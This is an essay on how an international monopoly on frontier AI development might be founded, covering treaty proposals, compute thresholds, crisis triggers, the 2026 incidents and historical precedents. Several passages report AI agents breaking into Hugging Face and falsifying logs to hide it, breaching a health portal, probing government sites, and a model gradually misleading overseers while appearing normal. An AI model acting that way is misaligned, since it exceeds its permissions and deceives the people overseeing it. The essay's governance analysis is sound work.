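# Pathways by which an international AI monopoly could come into being

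## What an international AI monopoly would be, and what any route to it must supply

An international AI monopoly is a body that several governments oversee and that is, in law or in fact, the only developer of frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI systems and the training runs that would surpass them. One argument for such a body is that companies and countries are racing to build these systems, and whoever slows down to check for danger falls behind. A single developer with no rival could stop to check without that risk. Shared oversight should also keep any one government or company from controlling the technology alone. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites the Atomic Development Authority as a precedent. This body, proposed in the years after the Second World War, would have been the sole international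 owner of dangerous nuclear technology, but governments never founded it.

### The MAGIC proposal

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the simplest version of an international AI monopoly in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do. Under their proposed treaty, one facility would develop advanced AI, and the signatories would outlaw such development everywhere else.

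The proposed facility would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. "Exclusive" means that it would hold the monopoly. "Safety-focused" means that researchers would first build systems about as capable as GPT-4, a leading model of the time, in a form they could prove safe. They would then extend these systems slowly, halting whenever they lacked that proof. Security would be modeled on nuclear weapons work, with computers kept off the internet, scientists who see only their own part of the project, and prison for anyone who leaks. "Collective" means that any country could join and that members would share what the facility produces, beginning with things like new medicines. Because this openness makes secrecy harder, the proposal is for many countries to join the moratorium but only a few people to work in the laboratory.

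The moratorium can be enforced through computing power, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find more easily than data or ideas. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ floating point operations (FLOP, the number of arithmetic steps in a training run). Cloud providers would refuse anything larger, and members would register advanced chips and deny them to countries outside the treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is already over that limit. A draft treaty from 2026 sets the limit at 10²⁷. Whoever founds the monopoly has to define frontier AI and keep revising the definition as training methods improve.

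Hausenloy and colleagues describe the arrangement they propose fairly well but leave open how governments would establish it. They state that they "do not address the political feasibility" of the moratorium, and they spend two sentences on how it might begin. In their account, the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced development impose national moratoria, and an international treaty grows out of these. Their main precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It seems a weak precedent for this purpose because manufacturers could switch to a substitute and no country had to hand an industry over to a common owner.

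### Monopoly in law, monopoly in fact, and a ban

An international body has a monopoly in law when a treaty or a set of national laws forbids everyone else to train frontier AI systems. It can also have a monopoly in fact, without any ban, if it is so far ahead or owns so many more chips that nobody else can build anything comparable. The research organisation Forethought, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), would accept either, as long as the arrangement also keeps the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

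A monopoly in law breaks when someone trains in secret or leaves the treaty, while a monopoly in fact breaks when followers catch up. Catching up can happen fast. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would draw level in around six months. Forethought's design relies on both kinds of monopoly. Members and cooperative outsiders give up large training runs, and the common project pays for runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, to stay ahead of whoever refuses. A monopoly in fact could also arise without a plan. If AI systems begin to improve AI research, so that progress speeds up sharply (an "intelligence explosion"), the first project to reach AGI might become a world government in practice, a possibility Forethought discusses in *AGI and World Government*.

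A ban is a different regime, because under it nobody develops the most advanced systems. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a ban that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for everyone and puts runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under monitoring, potentially for decades. Much of the machinery for finding chips and punishing violators would serve a monopoly equally well. Supporters of a ban and supporters of a monopoly disagree about whether anyone, given time and no competitors, could safely build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how. If they are right, a treaty that exempts one laboratory only moves the danger to that laboratory. It is also easier to ask a government to accept a ban that applies to everyone than one that exempts whoever proposes it.

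Hausenloy and colleagues wrote that their aim was "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". But a facility that must halt whenever proof of safety is missing might amount to a ban for years. Miotti, one of the three, has since put prohibition first, urging governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

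Other proposals would increase the number of developers. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026), describes an international regime without a monopoly. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, after which all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

### What every route must supply

Whatever the order of events, the founders of a monopoly need six things: control of the existing developers, control of chips and data centres, the consent or acquiescence of the states that could build a rival, a way to deal with those that refuse, money, and an agreed rule for making decisions.

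The developers are private companies that own both the expertise and the trained models. Governments could merge them, as Brundage suggests in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* with his "CERN for AI", a single secure project named after the European physics laboratory. Governments could also hire them, as in Forethought's proposal, which would contract the work out to one or more firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The firms may not want this. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI asks for common safety standards among companies that continue to compete. It argues against one company winning everything rather than against an international body, but the arrangement it describes has no place for a sole developer.

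Chips look easier to control. About 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of *AI 2040*. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence and police agencies look for the rest through supply-chain records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. But the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. Ho and colleagues cite estimates of a tenfold fall every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years, and the number of possible violators would grow. A monopoly that controlled only the largest clusters would slowly weaken unless it lowered its threshold, which would bring more and more ordinary computing under its control.

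A state can consent by signing the agreement, or acquiesce by staying outside it and not building advanced AI. The United States and China matter most because most frontier development happens there, and Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition containing both would draw in nearly everyone else. Countries that make essential parts of the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, also have leverage because they could withhold the equipment. Ho and colleagues write that states hold back from agreements of this weight because they suspect that others will cheat and fear that inspectors will pass secrets to their adversaries. They add that a small club of like-minded states can decide more easily but may then find it harder to enlist the rest.

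The proposals combine rewards for countries that cooperate with penalties for those that refuse. In Forethought's scheme, countries "in good standing" get cheap access to the project's models, a share of the equity and a promise that nobody will use AI against their sovereignty, while the others lose all AI-related trade. Scher and colleagues list export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt a forbidden project as a last resort. Trade penalties should work well against a country that imports its chips and models. They would have much less effect on a state with a large chip industry and frontier AI companies of its own, so a refusal by China or the United States would be much harder to overcome than any other.

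Money becomes a serious obstacle if the body is to stay ahead. Forethought extrapolates that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and thinks it might be politically hard to put that much into one project. It proposes raising money by selling equity to governments and companies. Hausenloy and colleagues specify neither a budget nor a voting rule, though the body would need a way to decide when to train a larger model, when to halt and who gets access. Scher and colleagues would start with a council of two, the United States and China, because fewer parties can change course faster. Forethought prefers weighted voting, in which a country's votes depend on its investment, with extra requirements for the most serious decisions.

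### Four routes

A monopoly could begin with a crisis. If an AI system did serious harm, or came close enough to make the danger plain to the public and to governments (a warning shot), the states that host the leading developers might act together while the fear lasted. They would probably start with an emergency halt to large training runs and agree on a treaty later. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a version that doesn't require a disaster, in which the United States would pause frontier development for a month once AI crossed an agreed capability threshold and convene other countries to draft treaties.

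An alliance of democracies could begin earlier, out of foresight or because the allies fear that an American monopoly would shut them out. In Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network, a few democracies form a bloc through a quick provisional treaty, strike a deal with Washington and then invite other countries, including China. The founders need not include a superpower. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues for a partnership of "bridge powers", though such a group would have to reach the frontier of AI before it could hold a monopoly.

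A single state could also gather its developers into a government programme, usually for security reasons, and later admit other countries because it wants their money, chips, talent or trust. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the American version that some people favour, a "Manhattan project for AI" in competition with a Chinese equivalent. A programme with that purpose would have to change character before it could share control. Some designs do allow for international cooperation. The design in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), for example, includes a team that develops ways to verify international limits on AI.

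The last route depends on a decisive lead, an advantage so large that one country could impose its will on all its rivals. The leader offers the others a share in control and benefits, and guarantees of their sovereignty, if they abandon their own AI programmes. This offer is the route's first step, and its founders are the leader and the countries that accept. The leader's promises are hard to believe because it keeps growing stronger after everyone has signed.

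Governments could combine these routes. A crisis might push an alliance to sign a treaty that its diplomats had been drafting for years, or allies might join an existing national project. The MAGIC paper briefly sketches one such mixture, in which a few countries adopt national moratoria and a treaty follows.

### The position in December 2026, and two yardsticks

No international AI monopoly exists as of December 2026, and private companies lead the field. President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), while Xi Jinping has called for international cooperation. The two governments are competing, but in September they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S.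 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and on a channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

The routes from there can be compared on two measures. The first is time. After deciding to create the body, the founders must get it working before somebody outside the arrangement builds the systems it was meant to control. Nobody knows how long they have, and Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes the task harder, because chips spread and AI may begin to speed up its own development.

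The other yardstick is acceptance, which political theorists call legitimacy. A monopoly has it if governments and ordinary people, especially those with no part in the founding, regard it as entitled to its power. A government that sees the monopoly as a tool of foreign powers has more reason to build AI in secret, or to leave once it can. Speed may well conflict with acceptance. Ho and colleagues suggest that small groups of leading states may have to deal with urgent risks at first, while lasting consensus may need a broad membership. Forethought concedes that its list of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control.

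## A crisis as the trigger

Many people who work on AI risk assume that governments will do little until an AI system causes serious damage. If they are right, an international monopoly would begin with a disaster or a near miss. Investigators would have to trace the event to AI, and the finding would have to alarm the public and people in power. Somebody would need to have a proposal ready while the alarm lasted. The leaders of the states that host frontier developers would have to want it and agree on terms.

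Any of these steps can fail, so the whole sequence is less likely than any one step. Suppose an event has happened, and each of the five later steps (attribution, alarm, proposal, willing leaders, agreement) has a 70% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have. Governments would then reach an agreement about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a treaty can be unlikely even when a shocking event is quite likely. For a monopoly, the parties must also decide to let one common body continue the work that everyone else gives up.

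### How a crisis opens a policy window

The political scientist John Kingdon developed a general account of why some crises change policy and others do not. He described three streams in politics that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, a disaster, a shocking statistic or an obvious failure makes a condition hard to ignore. In the policy stream, experts work out proposals that look feasible and affordable, often years before any politician asks for them. The political stream consists of the public mood, changes of leadership and pressure from interest groups. When the three streams meet, a "policy window" opens briefly and major change becomes possible. People Kingdon called "policy entrepreneurs" keep a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem has just caught attention.

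The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 opened such a window without a disaster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Thousands of researchers signed open letters about AI risk, European legislators amended their AI Act, and several countries set up AI safety institutes. But the international summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park produced only a non-binding declaration. A possible explanation, based on Kingdon's model, is that the problem was widely recognized but hardly any treaty text existed and no major government was asking for a treaty.

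Past crises suggest that five conditions make an international agreement more likely: a body with technical expertise and the diplomatic standing to convene states already exists, the cause of the crisis is clear, the harm crosses borders so that no country can deal with it through its own laws alone, the major powers have compatible interests, and a workable remedy is available. The Chernobyl accident and the ozone hole met most of these conditions, while Three Mile Island did no harm abroad and a dispute over the origin of Covid-19 hindered cooperation. The conditions are a rough guide at best, because they are drawn from a handful of famous cases. AI does not meet the first condition, because no body combines expertise in frontier AI with the standing to convene the United States and China.

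### Which events would work as a warning

The five conditions mostly describe the world in which a shock arrives. The shock itself also has to be of the right kind. To work as a warning about superintelligence, it would have to pass eight tests:

- It is likely enough to happen at all.
- It is timely, meaning that it comes while governments can still prevent something worse.
- It is visceral, so that people notice and remember it.
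- It is sudden, because people get used to harm that builds up slowly.
- It is unexpected, since an event that people fully predicted gives them no reason to change their minds.
- People attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was really responsible.
- It causes a backlash against further AI development, where it might instead have caused enthusiasm for more.
- A response is available, with well-placed advocates and a policy that they have already worked out.

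The last test depends on preparation and hardly at all on the type of event. The others separate the usual candidates quite sharply.

A pandemic created with the help of AI is unfortunately plausible, and it would be visceral, sudden and unexpected. But it would probably fail as a trigger because it would be hard to link to AI. Scientists still dispute where Covid-19 came from, and a pathogen might show no sign that AI helped design it. The company whose model the attacker used might be able to reveal the link, but only if it had kept the conversations and was willing to disclose them, and a careful attacker would use a model that nobody monitors. A backlash against AI is also doubtful, because governments would be using AI to look for treatments. A severe pandemic might even distract governments from AI while development continued.

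Military uses of AI are less likely triggers. An estimated 80,000 American personnel use the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data to speed up the choice of targets, but much of this work is secret, and it has grown gradually since 2017. Armed robots would make more shocking pictures, but Ukraine captured a position with unmanned machines alone in April 2026, and the press covers such assaults as defence industry news. Ukraine's general staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30 per cent, so the public may well want more of them. If AI wrote software that let one drone defeat ten, countries that had fallen behind would be alarmed, but they would probably respond by investing to catch up.

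Attacks on infrastructure come closest to meeting the conditions for a trigger. In 2021 criminals held the billing systems of the Colonial Pipeline to ransom, and the operator shut the pipeline down, which caused fuel shortages and panic buying and drew in the White House directly. A 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid was technically more impressive and cut off about 230,000 people, but the power came back within hours and few people outside the security profession remember it. An attack therefore has to disrupt daily life for some time. Investigators could often establish that AI was involved, because agents work faster than people can and the model's provider may have records. The attack is less likely to come as a surprise, because experts have warned of such attacks for years. The backlash might also not be directed at AI. If a hostile state carried out the attack, most of the anger would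 fall on that state. Developers could also argue that AI is needed for defence, as Anthropic did in 2025 after it disrupted a largely automated hacking operation that had used its Claude model.

It is therefore quite plausible that no event will both come in time and push governments towards restraint. The tests may be a little too strict, since each is a matter of degree and a very large harm might make up for weak surprise or disputed attribution. But loss of control over AI, the main danger an international monopoly is meant to prevent, may never produce a single dramatic moment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes a gradual erosion of human oversight, in which a model first withholds information, then misleads people, and then acts against their intentions while appearing normal most of the time. It proposes five levels of severity for policymakers, and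 level four begins when people may no longer be able to reverse what is happening.

### Shocks that lead somewhere else

Alarm can prompt governments to act but lead them away from a shared institution. Most Americans were vaguely aware of Soviet advances before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, but the launch frightened them. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act within a year, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. A rival's AI breakthrough could likewise frighten a country into a national crash programme.

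People can also use harm caused by weak AI to argue for building stronger AI. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon, after which the AI companies say they must hurry to build better defences against pandemics. It also argues that warning shots will almost always come from weak AI, because a rogue superintelligence would leave nobody able to respond. That seems right about the extreme case, but there may be a middle range in which a system is capable enough to frighten governments and still makes mistakes that let people stop it.

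Narrow rules are a third possibility, and perhaps the most common one, because officials tend to look for the least burdensome measure that addresses the most recent event. If agents break out of a test environment, a regulator can require stronger isolation for tests, which would be sensible but would leave the race between developers unchanged.

The type of crisis affects which institution looks like the natural remedy. An accident in which a system escapes its developer's control is the most likely to lead to a monopoly, because rival governments all lose from it and a single supervised developer would address the complaint that competition left no time for checks. Misuse by criminals or terrorists raises the question of who should have access to powerful models. Governments could respond by licensing developers, screening users or restricting the publication of model weights (the files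 that allow anyone to run a model), none of which requires merging developers.

A demonstration of capability seems more likely to strengthen national control. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) describes what happened after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April because of its skill at cyberattacks. The head of the US National Security Agency (NSA) confirmed that Mythos had broken into almost all of its classified systems within hours. The Trump administration then set up voluntary reviews of models before release. When Anthropic released a scaled-back version, the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from it, and the company had to disable both models. Miotti, who heads ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban, cites these measures as signs that Washington takes the security threat seriously but misses the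 larger danger. With the export controls, the government also tried to keep a dangerous capability from other countries rather than share it.

A near-war over AI would probably lead to an arrangement between the two powers involved. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in June 1963 and agreed a treaty limiting nuclear tests that August. Broader agreements such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 came years later. The United States and China might also begin with a hotline and mutual limits, and could conceivably go on to a joint project. Having settled the crisis between themselves, though, they would have little reason to give other countries a vote.

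### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents also falsified logs to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report that the American broadcaster VOA cites. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

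These events do well on some of the eight tests. They actually happened, and early enough for governments to act. Attribution, which would be difficult in an AI-made pandemic, was hardly a problem because the agents ran on one company's models, and in the Australian case a government named the company. The Australian breach also crossed a border, as the historical conditions require. But the incidents were not visceral. They closed no hospitals and emptied no petrol stations, and most people have never used Hugging Face. They also did not seem very sudden to the public, because the details came out over weeks. Some of the backlash fell on one firm. California accused OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public" by testing models without safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *‘It’s not fine’* (2026).

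Companies responded before governments did. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, it paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government sites, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" drew more attention to the danger. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for independent evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He and Sam Altman of OpenAI briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, the Associated Press also reported.

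Three days later, a summit in Washington produced an American-Chinese incident channel but no major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* that the accompanying Super Intelligence Dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and let each side alert the other to serious incidents. None of these aims would limit what either country may build.

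Even the alert channel needs a lot of work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might already be near the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. The channel has no mechanism for joint control, but it could still help a monopoly form indirectly, because the two governments could check each other's accounts after a larger incident.

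In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and said that the United States would not allow anything that controlled or stifled it. He has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the country back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). At the same meeting, Xi Jinping urged both countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

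The next large meeting is the G20 summit of leading economies, which Trump will host in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Digi24, *SUA simplifică agenda summitului G20 și nu îi invită pe șefii FMI*, 2026). A White House official said in September that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, 2026). The American agenda lists AI under innovation (NDTV Profit, *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, 2026). So the incidents of the summer do not seem to have changed the American position on international institutions.

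It is debatable how much this tells us about a larger shock. It is hard to say even what these incidents caused, since the Mythos affair had already worried governments. But the main obstacle to a treaty seems to have been unwilling leaders, as attribution had gone well and a draft treaty already existed. A disaster with many deaths would cause much more alarm and might change what a president wants, or who is president. It would not necessarily change the belief that the race is worth winning, which McGuire attributes to China and Trump states for the United States. The contrast between the two nuclear accidents also suggests that a mild incident's failure to produce a treaty is weak evidence about what a severe one would do. A long run of mild incidents could even make a treaty less likely, if people come to see rogue agents as an ordinary nuisance.

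### The outages before Shenzhen

From 12 to 17 November a series of failures hit the United States. Microsoft's email and office services failed on the 12th. On the 13th the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide for several hours, and airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, according to UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026). JPMorgan Chase's banking services, Apple and a classified NSA network had trouble over the following days. Unlike the summer's incidents, these were sudden and visceral enough that some people went out to buy generators.

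Officials denied that a cyberattack or AI agents had caused the failures. The FAA blamed a newly installed router, and the transportation secretary said the agency's new AI tool had played no part, though he admitted four days later that the root cause was still unclear, the Los Angeles Times reported. Microsoft found no evidence of interference by AI and traced its outage partly to a software bug from July. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that AI was the likely cause, but he was passing on the opinion of an unnamed person in the technology industry, according to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026).

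The better-supported account is that AI contributed to the outages indirectly. Citing the *Washington Sun*, Tangermann (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* that sources on Wall Street and at the NSA told Congress that hurried updates against flaws that AI can find had overloaded old systems. His headline overstates this evidence, since people decided to install the updates. Senator Mark Warner gave a similar explanation, as did the specialists whom *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) cites from the *Guardian*. This explanation may well be true of some of the outages, but it does not fit what Microsoft said about its own.

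This example combines strong alarm with confusion about the cause. Much of the public fear was about a rumoured global cyberattack. The official explanations call for better-tested updates and newer equipment, and even the indirect explanation involving AI calls for spending on defence. None of these measures requires a common AI developer.

### Texts ready for a crisis

Kingdon's model implies that the proposals already written when a policy window opens strongly shape the result. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft ban with this in mind, and want it "ready to implement once the political will to do so exists". The draft includes a full text with commentary and a plan for reaching the final agreement in stages, which matters because finding every advanced chip would take a government longer than the day it might need to announce a halt.

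Limits on training would not be enough, because researchers could discover methods that need less computing power. The agreement therefore also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Interviews with researchers and whistleblower reports would help enforce this ban. Inspectors would monitor chips to see whether their owners are training new models or only running existing ones. The United States and China could also each check the other by its own means, since neither would trust the other's claims. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up useful AI, end the United States' lead, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections and create some openings for authoritarian rule. In the abstract of the version published in conference proceedings on 15 July 2026, they still write that the political will does not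 exist.

A ban also has some political support. Miotti wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home first and then negotiate a treaty with verification. He points out that both Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, called for a prohibition in 2025, and that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have warned of the danger. So if a crisis came soon, a ban would already have a detailed text and supporters from across the political spectrum.

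Plans for a monopoly are less developed than plans for a halt. The MAGIC proposal leaves so much of the institution undefined that negotiators who wanted a common facility would probably have to start from someone else's proposal for a halt and add an exemption. They would then have to agree on the facility's ownership, staffing, funding and voting rules while governments were still alarmed. It might be easier to sign the halt at once and leave the facility for later talks. The halt could then create demand for the facility, because governments would want the benefits of new systems, and a joint laboratory would let work resume without a race. But the halt would also give each government time to prepare a national programme for when it ended.

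### Whether to wait for a warning

The argument for relying on a warning shot starts from the current lack of will for a binding agreement. Abstract warnings from scientists and even company leaders have not produced a treaty, and people tend to act on a danger once it becomes concrete. AI systems are also strong at some tasks and poor at others, so it is reasonable to expect failures that frighten people before any failure that kills everyone. On this view, campaigning for a binding agreement before such a failure means spending effort when it is least likely to succeed.

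Critics reply that the warning may never come, or may come too late. Miotti thinks cheaper training might make monitoring impossible within a few years, in which case a crisis would create the will to act after the means had gone. There is also an obvious moral objection to hoping for a disaster. Other critics think a disaster is unnecessary. They argue that politicians can usually wait for the first accident because it will not kill them personally, but a single AI failure might kill everyone, and leaders who understood this would treat it like the threat of war. Their favourite example is nuclear weapons, whose power governments grasped before anyone had detonated one. The example only partly supports their argument, because understanding the danger was not enough. After the war, Washington and Moscow both professed to want nuclear disarmament but could not agree on how to do it.

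Much of the disagreement is about how people will interpret an ambiguous event. One person may see a warning shot where another sees a minor bug that engineers fixed the same week, and the agents at Hugging Face can be read either way. Governments could reduce this problem by deciding beforehand what would count. They could agree, for instance, that an event at level four on a scale like IST's would trigger a temporary halt to large training runs. They would have to define the event and verify it jointly, and a government might still break its promise. But it would then have to explain why it was ignoring a test it had accepted, which is harder than arguing, without a prior agreement, that nothing serious had happened. The American-Chinese incident channel is a possible place to negotiate such a trigger, if the two governments ever want one.

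## How fast crises have produced international institutions

Even if a crisis convinced governments to create an international AI monopoly, they would still have to agree on a text, bring it into force and set up a body that could act on it. Earlier crises give some idea of how long this takes. The table lists nine international responses, ordered by the time from the shock to an agreed text. The dates for the International Energy Agency (IEA), the Chernobyl notification treaty and the Pandemic Agreement come from the institutions themselves, and the rest are commonly cited dates.

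| Shock and response | Shock to agreed text | Text to entry into force | Entry into force to a body that can act | Deepest obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001: Security Council Resolution 1373 | 17 days (28 September 2001) | None | Weeks (a new Council committee) | Coordinating policy |
| Gas attack near Damascus, 21 August 2013: removal of Syria's chemical weapons | 5 weeks (27 September 2013) | None | Days (inspectors from an existing agency) | Inspecting and removing weapons |
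| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986: conventions on notification and assistance | 5 months (26 September 1986) | 1 month (27 October 1986) and 5 months (26 February 1987) | None (existing agency) | Sharing information |
| Failure of Lehman Brothers, September 2008: Financial Stability Board | About 7 months (April 2009) | No treaty | About 3 months (June 2009) | Coordinating policy |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962: Moscow-Washington hotline | 8 months (June 1963) | None | 2 months (August 1963) | Sharing information |
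| Oil embargo, October 1973: IEA | 13 months (18 November 1974) | 14 months (19 January 1976), but provisional application from signature | None (first board meeting on the day of signature) | Coordinating policy |
| Ozone hole, spring 1985: Montreal Protocol | About 28 months (16 September 1987) | 15 months (1 January 1989) | None (governments apply the limits) | Coordinating policy, with cuts in production |
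| India's nuclear test, May 1974: Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nearly 4 years (early 1978) | No treaty | None (governments apply the guidelines) | Coordinating policy |
| Covid-19, January 2020: Pandemic Agreement | 5 years 4 months (20 May 2025) | Not in force in December 2026 | Not yet | Sharing information and medicines |

Governments agreed on a text within a year in five of the nine cases, and they did not have to build an organisation from nothing in any of the five. Resolution 1373 required every state to freeze terrorists' money and make financing them a crime. The Security Council could already bind all UN members, so no parliament had to ratify anything. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the financial regulators of the large economies, replaced a smaller forum that already had a secretariat. The inspectors sent to Syria came from the organisation that already policed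 the worldwide ban on chemical weapons. The hotline between Washington and Moscow required only a cable and the agreement of the two governments.

These figures depend a good deal on the starting point. Scientists first warned about the ozone layer in 1974, so one could equally say the Montreal Protocol took thirteen years. The time from the decision to create a body can also be much shorter than the time from the shock. The IEA's founders needed nine months after the conference at which they decided to act together. The pandemic negotiators have already used five years.

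### Chernobyl and the agency that already existed

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. It gave a full account on 25 August at a meeting with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A month later, a special session of the agency's General Conference adopted two conventions. One obliges a state to report the time, place and nature of any accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border. The other sets out how states offer help.

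The newsletter The Option Space, which compared several crises for their lessons about AI, credits the speed largely to the IAEA. During the Cold War, neither side would readily have attended a conference called by the other, but the Soviet Union was already a member of the agency. The agency's staff also had both nuclear expertise and experience in drafting treaties. The newsletter suggests that the talks would otherwise have taken years, which seems a fair guess, since the Mine Ban Treaty took 14 months even with an unusually fast procedure.

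According to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), the notification treaty needed the consent of only three states to enter into force. Three consented on the day of adoption, and the treaty took effect thirty days later. The assistance treaty also needed three, and it took effect the following February, according to Wikipedia's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. An AI treaty could set a similarly low threshold, but this would help only if the United States and China were among the first to ratify.

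Governments agreed on the conventions quickly, partly because the conventions required little of them. Every government kept full control of its reactors and promised to warn its neighbours of accidents. This duty covers only listed facilities and activities, and states may choose whether to report other nuclear accidents.

### The oil embargo and a new agency inside an old one

The IEA's founders agreed to much more in about a year. In late 1973 Arab oil producers embargoed the United States, the Netherlands and several other countries, and the price of oil more than quadrupled. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of industrial democracies, had a scheme for sharing oil among its European members. Activating the scheme required unanimous agreement, which governments knew they could not get, so nobody formally proposed activating it.

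Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, suggested a joint energy group in a speech in London on 12 December 1973. Thirteen consumer countries met in Washington in February 1974, and all except France agreed to continue. Their officials negotiated in Brussels from March to November. According to the official history of the International Energy Agency (IEA), they placed the new agency inside the OECD because it offered staff, premises, legal status and a reputation in economic analysis. But they insisted on autonomy, because OECD members that stayed out could otherwise have vetoed the agency's decisions. The founders didn't know until shortly before the OECD vote whether France would block the plan. France abstained, and sixteen countries signed the agreement three days later.

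Members of the International Energy Agency promised to hold emergency oil stocks, prepare ways of cutting consumption, and share supplies in a severe shortage. They replaced unanimity with majority and weighted voting for most decisions. The secretariat could start the sharing system once supplies fell below an agreed level, without waiting for ministers to vote. Members applied the treaty provisionally from the day they signed it, to avoid a delay while parliaments ratified it. They left the details of their long-term programme to the new board, which settled them in 1976.

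The International Energy Agency is the best precedent among the nine for founding a capable body quickly, but it had some advantages that an AI monopoly might lack. Its founders were allies with a shared interest in protecting themselves against the oil producers, who were not members, and no government gave up its oil industry. The agency did not use its emergency system until January 1991, during the Gulf War. The dates therefore show how quickly it could legally act, but are little evidence of how well it would have coped with a second embargo in 1975.

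### The ozone hole and a producer that expected to gain

In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States restricted their use in spray cans, and then public interest faded. In 1985 British scientists reported a "hole" over Antarctica, a loss of about 40 per cent of the ozone each spring over an area the size of the United States. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

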